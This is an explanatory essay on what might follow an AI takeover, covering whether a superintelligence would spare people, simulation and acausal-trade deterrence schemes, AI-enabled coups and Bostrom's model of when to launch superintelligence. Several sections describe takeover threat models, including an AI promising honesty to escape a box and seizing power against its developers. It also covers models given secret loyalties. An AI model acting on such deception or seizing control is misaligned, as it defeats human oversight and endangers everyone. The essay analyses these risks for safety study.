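Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. After a complete takeover, people couldn't punish the AI, and they could flee only if several AIs had divided the world and competed for them. Under a single AI ruler, the outcome would therefore depend on whether that AI was short-sighted.

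### Whether people's work would stay worth more than their resources

In this model, a patient AI spares people only because the model assumes it has no better use for the resources they live on. Thompson defends that assumption with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but it would gain more by designing spacecraft and leaving the zinc to them.

Trade would give an AI reason to keep people alive if the AI had a fixed amount of attention to divide between jobs. But it could build machines just clever enough for jobs like zinc mining, and those machines could use the land and energy that people use now.

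Thompson's monopolist has no such option, and adding one changes the result. Keep the same numbers, but suppose that the AI can also seize everything, spend 200 on machines, and get 60 a year from them starting the next year. This is worth

100 − 200 + δ × 60 / (1 − δ).

| Patience (δ) | Taxing people | Taking everything | Replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
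| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 440 |

An impatient AI loots people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them with machines. The numbers are invented, but a sufficiently patient AI will prefer machines whenever they would yield more each year than people pay in tax, however much it takes to build them. Thompson is hopeful because an AI would have a long life, but in that case a long life would be a reason to worry.

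Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, though its industry might still do them great harm. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to do less damage, and that they would try harder to find the money if the damage was greater. But if the AI really has no use for anything people own or make, they have nothing to bribe it with. A real AI that ignored people might also build over their fields, whereas people ignored by the AI in the game about credit can go on growing their own food.

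Thompson's argument is strongest for the period when AIs still need people to run mines and chip plants. Even then, it applies to people only while they are useful, so it gives the AI no reason to feed anyone too old or ill to work. The workers could also have bad lives, since Thompson accepts that the ruler in the model could be a slave owner who provides food and healthcare because healthy slaves produce more.

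### Payment by aliens

An AI that had no use for human work might still have reason to keep people if somebody else would pay for them. Soares, who is generally pessimistic about trade, concedes that an AI might scan human brains and store the scans in case it met aliens who wanted to buy them. Kind aliens might then run the scans and give people a little space to live in.

This gives an AI a reason to keep recordings, which would take up little room, but no reason to keep anyone alive in the meantime. Soares doesn't count it as trade between people and the AI, since people would have died and would be relying on the compassion of strangers. The AI would also have to think it likely enough that such aliens exist, that it will meet them, and that they will want humans more than whatever else it has to sell.

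### Bargains without communication

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other. For example, two people might sit in separate rooms, each with a button that gives the other person $100 and takes $10 from whoever presses it. If each can predict the other accurately, and presses only if they predict the other will too, both can end up $90 richer.

Some people hope that a bargain like this could save humanity. There may be many worlds like ours, for instance as branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In some of them, people might build a superintelligence that does what they want. Those people could offer to make some paperclips for AIs that want paperclips in the worlds where people failed, if those AIs spare the people there.

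Soares argued against several hopes of this kind in a 2022 essay on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Some theories recommend cooperating with anyone who can predict you, and Soares thinks people mistake this for friendliness. An AI that followed such a theory would cooperate only when that got it more of what it wanted. It would not normally cooperate with a rock that had "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock stays the same whatever the AI does.

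Soares thinks an AI would have little reason to keep a promise to people, because they probably couldn't tell whether it was honest. Suppose people have an AI locked in a box and will release it if it promises them half the universe. They study it, decide there is a 50% chance it is honest, and let it out because those seem like good odds. A treacherous AI that looked the same to them would also get out, and it would end up with the whole universe instead of half. Honesty benefits the AI only if people can tell what it will really do and would keep a treacherous one in the box. Soares suspects anyone who understood an AI's mind that well could build one that was on their side from the start.

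Soares also considers a plan to fool the AI with simulations. People would ask it for half the universe, then use that half to run many copies of the AI that think they are still in the past, rewarding the ones that are generous. If the rewards came to 1% of the universe, a generous AI would end up with 51% of it and a selfish one with 100%, so an AI that wants paperclips would keep everything.

### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

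Matolcsi (2024) argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that Soares's essay leaves out the strongest version of the plan. In this version, the people who run the simulations live in worlds where they kept control of AI, so they don't depend on the AI's generosity for resources. They simulate many societies that are about to build AI and watch any AI that takes over. If it leaves people alive and free, and binds itself to keep doing so before it is clever enough to tell that it is in a simulation, they give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

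An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether its world is real. Let q be its estimate of the chance that it is in one of these simulations. If the world is real, sparing people means giving up one planet. If the world is simulated, sparing them earns ten. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare people when

10 × q > 1 − q,

which is true if q is more than one in eleven. The real sacrifice might be a delay to the AI's expansion instead of a planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, and thinks enough people would be willing to pay more than that to save their friends and families.

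Matolcsi admits that the word "bamboozle" in the title is misleading, because the plan is a form of acausal trade, not a trick. People in lucky worlds give up planets so that people in unlucky ones can live. The plan also avoids threats, which Soares expects a sensible AI to ignore because giving in would invite more.

In the discussion that followed, Soares raised a different problem: the lucky worlds might be too rare to offer enough in trade. Someone can think humanity has a 20% chance of success without thinking that 20% of the branches starting from today will go well, because nearly all of them may go the same way and we just don't know which. If success now would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, it would happen in only one branch out of 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². The survivors could then give up everything they had and still struggle to buy a single star for people in the other branches.

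Matolcsi replied that history is too chaotic for that. A war or an early death could change who builds AI and how, and people in worlds that split from ours decades ago could also trade with the AI. Soares agreed that going back fifty years would make a big difference, because different people would be born. But the people in those worlds would have many more failed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

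Greenblatt suggested that civilisations, including alien ones, could insure each other against AI takeover. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand avoids takeover, each of those gives up a millionth of its resources, and the difficulty of finding and compensating the right AIs reduces the benefit another thousandfold. That leaves about a trillionth of a universe for each civilisation that failed, perhaps enough to keep its people alive as uploads. Soares answered that nobody wants to share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that you would want to join at the age of ten, before you knew whether you would smoke. The weak point is that no such agreement exists, so the AI would have to guess what unknown civilisations would have agreed to.

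The AI would also have to guess what our descendants would do. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, doubted that anyone alive today could bind them. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but would ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult might honour it if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai wasn't convinced, because people who wanted to fill the universe with as much good as possible might mind losing even that much.

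Another objection in the comments on Matolcsi's post was that an AI could run simulations too. Once it had conquered the universe, it could simulate its earlier self many times and reward the versions that took everything. If people had little chance of winning, the AI could run far more simulations than they could. Matolcsi answered that running simulations would use few resources compared with the rewards, and that some people would give up much more than one planet to save Earth. An AI that wanted as many planets as possible would never give up that much to gain one more.

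In the comments on the post, Soares came to accept that an AI should be willing to take the offer if the simulations were convincing enough. But Soares thought the simulations added nothing, because someone who would secretly test the AI and then reward it with two stars for giving up one could simply turn up and buy the people instead. The buyers might well be aliens with their own plans for humans, so Soares still expected any future that people got this way to be weird rather than nice.

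*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, another answer to Soares, goes further. In its scenario, simulators can alter even the mathematics and logic that an AI sees, so the AI can never rule out that it is being tested on how it treats the weak. But an AI that doubted logic would have little idea what the testers wanted. It might decide they wanted it to protect people, protect rocks, or create new beings instead of saving existing ones.

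A milder form of this problem affects Matolcsi's plan. If too many different beings might be running simulations, the AI can't please them all and may do what it wanted anyway. It might also refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. And like an AI caring slightly about people, the offer would do little to protect them during the takeover itself, since ten planets are worth very little compared with a universe.

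Oliver Habryka thought a trade between worlds could probably get an AI to leave people a planet, but that this should hardly affect what people do now. People who keep control of AI can use some of what they gain to help people in worlds that lost control. If people lose control in every world, nobody can offer an AI anything in return for sparing them.

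## The other outcomes, from survival without power to utopia

If an AI took over and spared people, because it cared about them slightly or hoped to be rewarded for it, they would live in a world it controlled. Their lives might be comfortable or terrible. Alternatively, people might keep control of AI and live far better than anyone does now. These possibilities matter when deciding whether to build a superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how large a risk of death people could accept from building one and still live longer on average.

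### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, gives a short summary of each. They can be grouped by who holds power and whether people survive:

| Who holds power | People live on | People die out |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence | Benevolent dictator, protector god, zookeeper, gatekeeper | Conquerors, descendants |
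| People who control a superintelligence | Enslaved god | None |
| People and machines together | Libertarian utopia, egalitarian utopia | None |
| People, with no superintelligence | 1984, reversion | Self-destruction |

In the conquerors scenario, an AI decides that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. In the descendants scenario, people die out gracefully and see the AIs that replace them as worthy children. Greenblatt wouldn't call this extinction if people had chosen it with full information.

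The zookeeper keeps some people alive, but they feel like zoo animals and are unhappy about it. The benevolent dictator enforces strict rules that most people are glad to have. The protector god makes people happy while letting them feel in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The gatekeeper interferes only enough to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. As a result, people have helpful robots, but their technology can never advance past a certain point.

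Not all of these futures begin with an AI takeover. A benevolent AI dictator would be misaligned if it had seized power against its developers' wishes, but not if they had built it to rule and it ruled as they intended. Daily life might be exactly the same in either case.

In the enslaved god scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth and new technology, which they can use for good or bad. In the libertarian utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because they respect each other's property. This arrangement would be fragile if AIs became much stronger than people. The egalitarian utopia has humans, cyborgs and uploads but no property, and everyone gets a guaranteed income.

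Superintelligence never arrives in the last three outcomes. In "1984", a surveillance state bans research into it. In "reversion", people return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish. In "self-destruction", humanity kills itself off by other means, such as nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

We can't tell from Tegmark's list how likely any of these futures is. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, he wanted readers to ask what they want to happen instead of passively asking what will happen. The list also omits a future in which most people suffer terribly and one in which a small group uses AI to rule everyone else, though the enslaved god scenario could easily lead to either.

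### Living under an AI ruler

If an AI spared people, they might be healthier and richer than they are today, whether they lived in their own cities, on a reserve or as uploads.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared people's possible future to the history of the English upper classes. Aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads. Duvenaud was describing a slow loss of influence, but the comparison is also useful for thinking about life after a takeover. A figurehead king can live very well, but his comfort depends on other people's decisions, and while Britain kept its monarchs, France and Russia executed theirs.

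Many writers would still call this an existential catastrophe, mainly because of how much people would lose. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at once. If humanity kept only Earth, with ten billion people, it would have

10¹⁰ ÷ 10²³ = 10⁻¹³,

or one ten-trillionth of that. To someone who cares equally about everyone who could ever live, this is nearly as bad as extinction, however happy the ten billion are.

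The argument assumes that the AI would do nothing worthwhile with everything else. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the usual reason for this assumption. Human values may be "fragile", so an AI with values only roughly like ours would create a future with almost none of what we care about. On this view, the AI's preferred future is about as bad as an empty universe. But if the AI filled other galaxies with happy beings, much less would be lost, as Greaves's doubts about extinction also suggest.

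Even people who don't care about other galaxies have reason to worry, because nobody could correct the AI's mistakes. If it held everyone to the values of the 2020s, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, people couldn't vote it out or count on it dying eventually, as a human dictator would.

Even so, most people would much rather live comfortably under an AI than die.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

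Some futures would be worse than everybody dying. Researchers use the term "s-risk", short for suffering risk, for futures with suffering on a far larger scale than anything in history. An AI could cause this without hating anyone. For example, an AI in a conflict with another AI might threaten to torture beings the other cares about, and then carry out the threat. An AI might also run vast numbers of simulated minds for research without caring what they felt.

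In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter called cousin_it raised a more familiar danger, that powerful people could make AI loyal to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. The commenter didn't trust them to be kind. Somebody had once suggested to cousin_it that a few generous rulers would set up "nature preserves" for the powerless, but cousin_it asked why most people would end up there rather than under a crueller ruler.

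Another participant replied that rulers would have no economic reason to keep servants once machines were better at every job. This participant expected most rich people to be selfish but not sadistic, and to help the poor if it cost the rich almost nothing. In the participant's view, a life of luxury in which everyone had to be grateful to an immortal emperor would be bad, but arguably better than today's world with its death and disease. cousin_it answered that powerful people also want to feel superior, and that ending forced labour wouldn't remove that motive.

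The economic argument is a fairly good reason to expect less slavery than in the past. It does little to rule out cruelty, because even a few sadists with total power over enough people could cause immense suffering. If the ruler could watch everyone and keep them alive, the powerless also couldn't escape by rebelling or dying.

### When people use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might get such power. AIs could replace the soldiers, police officers and officials whose refusals have limited even the worst dictators.

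Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers with robots that are openly loyal to one person. The leader of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the models they help to build. An army could then end up using these models without knowing whom they serve. Or a small group could have sole access to AIs that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions.

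People disagree about whether a human coup of this kind would be better than an AI takeover. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, argues that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Davidson writes in Forethought's newsletter that current models are much nicer, more patient and more honest than people, though heavier training for profitable work could change that.

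On LessWrong, a commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. The question had also been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks.

When comparing a human takeover with an AI takeover, it seems right to consider the kinds of people and AIs that would seize power, rather than a random person and a typical chatbot. Someone who uses AI to seize the world is probably more ruthless than most people, but an AI that seizes it has shown that it will do something its developers tried to prevent. A human coup looks much less likely to end in extinction, because a human ruler has relatives and friends, needs breathable air, and probably wants subjects. But a coup could make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters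 would have to trust their AIs with weapons and might have no loyal people left to stop the AIs if that trust was misplaced.

### What a good outcome would be

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the benefits of powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that makes 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten. This could eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. Amodei doesn't think intelligence alone would be enough, since experiments and clinical trials take time. He also hopes for less poverty and better mental health, but says that nothing about AI guarantees an advantage for democracy.

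Bostrom considers a more extreme version in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where technology has solved every practical problem. People wouldn't need to work, and much of their leisure would lose its point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill did the same thing, and parents might wonder whether a robot could raise their children better. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do, and some goals, such as honouring a family tradition, would still need a person.

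In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that most readers will respond to these scenarios with "yuck". That reaction suggests that people would disagree about what a utopia should be like. It isn't a strong objection to having such a future available, since people who disliked it could perhaps choose a simpler life.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse emphasize this disagreement in their essay series *Better Futures* (2025). They argue that even if humanity avoids catastrophe, it probably won't come close to the best future it could have. People in the past thought well of societies that kept slaves. Similarly, a future that seems wonderful to the people living in it could contain a moral disaster that few of them notice. For example, it might mistreat digital minds or waste most of the resources in space.

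MacAskill and Moorhouse think the value of a future may depend on many things that multiply together. As an illustration, if there were ten of them and a civilisation got 80% of the way on each, it would achieve only

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of what was possible. They doubt that everyone will come to agree on the right values. They have more hope that groups with different values will trade, so that each gets most of what it cares about, but threats or a concentration of power could prevent this.

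This matters for priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve 10% of the best possible value. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while making the surviving civilisation ideal would raise it to 80%. But people know much better what to do about extinction than about a disappointing utopia. And someone who thinks a world of healthy, free people is already close to the best possible would reject the 10% figure.

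### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers what the hope of a good outcome is worth to people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and everyone else will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. He therefore compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will probably die soon without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

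His simplest model has only two options, which are to launch a superintelligence now or never to launch one. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and half the population is younger than its early thirties. With a superintelligence, Bostrom assumes medicine could keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and if that never rose, they would live for another

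1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

on average. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 97% risk of death, people have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which is worth 42 years on average. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

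The 97% is the risk of extinction, not of misalignment. Bostrom adds that people might tolerate a higher chance of a misaligned superintelligence, plausibly even 100% on these assumptions, because such a system is far from certain to kill everyone.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no weight to future generations and values the 1,000th year of life as much as the first. Bostrom also deliberately sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as simulations and trade between superintelligences. The calculation treats death as the worst possible outcome. If there were a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable risk of death would fall to 77%. If that chance were 50%, no launch would be worthwhile even with no risk of extinction.

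### Why the fuller models favour a short pause

In reality, people can also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that research reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed percentage each year, but that some people die while they wait. These are some of the delays that give the longest expected life:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
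|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research makes rapid progress, people don't need to wait long. If it makes almost none, waiting does little good. The longest delays come from high risks that fall slowly but steadily. (For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but a reader pointed out that his formula gives 31.4.)

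The best moment to launch is when another year of waiting would save as much expected life as it loses. Let r be the rate at which the risk falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch, and m₁ the death rate afterwards. In Bostrom's model, people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have lived to enjoy the benefits.

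The 2.5% is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population. People have 40 years left on average because most of them will die when they are old, not because one in forty dies each year. Using the actual death rate in the formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 18.6% to about 6%. By a rough calculation, someone facing a 20% risk today should then wait about ten years instead of eight months. This is a serious problem for the shortest delays in the table, but it doesn't affect the 97% figure, which depends only on the averages.

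Bostrom makes the model more realistic in several ways. If people value the near future more than the distant future, they should usually wait longer, because most of the 1,400 years count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, they should wait less. If each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, they should be more cautious. These adjustments don't alter the general pattern much unless the starting risk is high and safety research makes little progress.

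In the fuller models, the timing of a pause matters most. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects this research to advance quickly at that point, then slow down once the easiest problems are solved.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away, launching it today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and research reduces that risk by 5% a year. The risk is about 30% by the time AGI exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for some time after. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, which reduces the risk to about 16%. Pausing for another year would lower it by less than one percentage point.

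If people could also speed up AI development, the best strategy in the model would be to skip the ten years entirely and launch after the same 1.3-year pause. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk of extinction at launch would then be about 26%, ten percentage points higher than if development took the full ten years. That could appeal only to someone who cares almost entirely about people alive today.

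Bostrom also models safety tests, in which developers launch sooner if the AI keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In others, testing shortens the pause because good results make people more confident.

A pause could also make things worse. Bostrom worries that if people paused too early, they would be less willing to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to secret or military projects. Computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when development resumed. A temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers that the leading company pause and use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says these leads are now only a few months, which is too short for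 a 1.3-year pause. Rival companies or countries would therefore need to agree to a pause that long.

### Future generations

The main objection to the paper is that it counts only people who already exist. This was surprising from Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to persuade people to care about the distant future. Oliver Habryka compared the approach to advising someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. Habryka said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

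Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this is the right moral view overall. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a single position. He added that governments spend much more on living citizens than on people who might exist in thousands of years. Habryka accepted that governments don't value the two groups equally, but thought nearly any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile and then lived happily until they died.

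Another participant defended Bostrom's focus with evidence about what people value. Birth rates are falling worldwide, and political debates are mostly about people alive today. A survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that when asked in the simplest way, people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. This is a good reply to the claim that most people put the distant future first, but Habryka's objection depends only on their caring about it to some extent.

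In a reader's calculation using Bostrom's model, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months, and people gain an average of 1,120 years of life. If people would give up 10% of those years to protect future generations, they would wait 11 years and still gain 1,008. A short delay is therefore best only if people are willing to sacrifice almost nothing for their descendants.

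### Consent

Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but people who don't want a superintelligence would still be at risk if somebody else launched one. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also thinks most people wouldn't accept even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

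Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly complained that Bostrom's paper leaves the patient's own preferences out of the decision. People want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as for the world to continue or for their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He expected that the decision about superintelligence would not be made through the most legitimate process, so people would need to know which choice to push for.

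That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about who may impose the risk. Häggström also fears that politicians or AI executives will treat the conclusions as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but when Kulveit made a similar complaint, he accepted that people might well quote the paper as if it did.

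Another commenter noticed that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. It would therefore justify killing 97% of the world's population so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he never meant the model to show that such a risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that many people care about how equally the results are shared. Both points are reasonable, and they mean that higher life expectancy alone can't justify a launch.

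### Other ways to extend life

Bostrom's comparison also depends on how long people could live without superintelligence. Several readers suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Suppose everyone had a 30% chance of being revived to live for another 1,400 years, provided AI didn't destroy the world first. The highest acceptable risk of doom in the simple model would then fall from 97% to about 67%.

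Others pointed to ordinary medical research, perhaps with help from AIs much weaker than a superintelligence. Bostrom does consider a medical breakthrough. In his scenario where AGI is ten years away and the initial risk is 80%, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if people's death rate had already fallen to that of a healthy 20-year-old when AGI arrived. But one reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he models the progress of safety research in great detail.

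Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought current cryonic methods had a decent chance of already preserving people well enough, but almost nobody signs up, and research on ageing has been slow. He also worried that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people while they waited. If people could become safe from both ageing and those dangers, he said, even someone who cared only about people alive today should favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

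## How likely writers think extinction and the other outcomes are

When someone gives a 20% chance of AI doom, the number could refer to an AI takeover, human extinction, or any permanent disaster that AI causes. Most people who have thought about these outcomes give them quite different probabilities, but news reports often confuse the three. The period matters too, since a 10% risk within ten years is much more alarming than a 10% risk over the whole future.

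### Takeover, extinction and p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control of society. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and people could survive a catastrophe like that.

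The chance of extinction depends on the chance of a takeover and on what a takeover would do to people:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(extinction without takeover).

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30% chance of takeover and a 25% chance that a takeover would end in extinction. She adds 1% for extinction without a takeover, for example from a disease that people design with an obedient AI. Her chance of extinction is then 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.01, or 8.5%. She also gives a 10% chance that a human dictator uses AI to rule forever. If she counts every takeover as doom, and no two of these disasters can happen together, her p(doom) is 30% + 1% + 10%, or 41%. She could honestly answer a reporter with 8.5%, 30% or 41%, depending on whether she means extinction, takeover or any of these disasters.

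Ben agrees with Anna about everything except what happens after a takeover, and he thinks a takeover would have a 95% chance of killing everyone. He therefore puts the chance of extinction at 29.5%, more than three times her estimate, though both have a p(doom) of 41%.

Some well-known figures aren't forecasts of these outcomes. Bostrom's 97%, for example, is the break-even point in his simplest model, and he doesn't claim the risk is that high. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with anything like current methods, but they could be nearly certain of that and still hope that governments ban the attempt.

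### Extinction after a takeover

Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate of what would follow a takeover. In the Redwood Research notes, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die, though he warns that he put little effort into the notes and that the topic is very speculative.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
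| A wish to kill or transform people | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

To reach the 15%, he first estimates that in about 70% of takeovers, AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people and that motive would be enough. In the other 30%, industry might kill most people. He lowers this to about 25% because some AIs would have a much stronger motive to spare people and others might not want to expand quickly. He thinks everyone would die in 15% of takeovers, and that a large share of people would die but some would survive in another 10%.

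Greenblatt gives an 8% chance that AIs would actively want to do something to people that would kill many of them, and a 4% chance that this would kill everyone. The 5% for the takeover itself applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction.

These figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Adding them is slightly too simple, since humanity can go extinct only once. If the three dangers were independent, the chance that at least one of them killed everyone would be

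1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%.

The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. For deaths, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people would die in takeovers that fall short of extinction, so the expected share of people killed is

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%.

About half of the expected deaths therefore come from scenarios in which some people survive, which readers can easily miss if writers quote only the probability of extinction.

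The result depends heavily on the chance that AIs have some motive to spare people, which Greenblatt puts at 85%. The reader who thought training was very unlikely to produce slight care for people put the chance at 10–15% at most for all possible motives combined, with most of that coming from trade with aliens. If that lower estimate is right and the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning holds, industry would kill most people in nearly 90% of takeovers. Nobody has a way to measure this chance, and Greenblatt's and the reader's estimates differ by a factor of about seven even though they accept almost all of the same arguments.

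Levin expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or that a tiny remnant survives in a kind of zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include worlds where no takeover happens, so his 29% is not comparable to Greenblatt's 25%. The comparable figure is the share of people Levin expects to die if there is a takeover, which is about 89%.

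Greenblatt expects about 50% of people to survive a takeover, and Levin expects 11%. Levin remarks that the 11% estimate is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view by subtraction but closer to Greenblatt's by ratio. If Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of death means that 1% survive on average, Levin's estimate is ten percentage points above theirs and about 39 below Greenblatt's. But Levin expects eleven times as many survivors as Yudkowsky and Soares do, while Greenblatt expects fewer than five times as many as Levin.

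Greenblatt doubts that these disagreements should change what most people do. People would lose control of the future whether a takeover had a 10% or a 90% chance of ending in extinction, and he thinks the future would probably be much worse as a result. That is a good reason for people working to prevent takeover not to argue about the number for long, though a weaker one for anyone who mainly wants to know whether their children would live.

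### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith's report from 2021 gives a probability for each of his six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building very capable AIs that plan is possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them attractive to use | 40% |
| Some seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
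| AIs permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's first five probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of something close to takeover, and multiplying all six gives about 5%. Neither figure is the probability of extinction, since people might survive after losing power. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

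Small changes in the probabilities of the premises can produce a revision like that. If each of the first five were ten percentage points higher, the total would be 12%. Recent progress alone would account for much of the change. After a year in which AI broke into a hardened test network without help and sped up AI research, 65% by 2070 looks too low for the first premise. Raising only the first two premises to 95% brings the total to about 9%.

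Multiplying probabilities can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Someone who splits an argument into many steps and cautiously gives each one 70% or 80% will end up with a small number, even if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if Carlsmith's first four premises were true, AIs would already have done more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and it would be odd to give the fifth premise the same probability as someone who knew only that AIs could plan. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is meant to assume that the earlier premises are true, but people find it hard to fully imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened.

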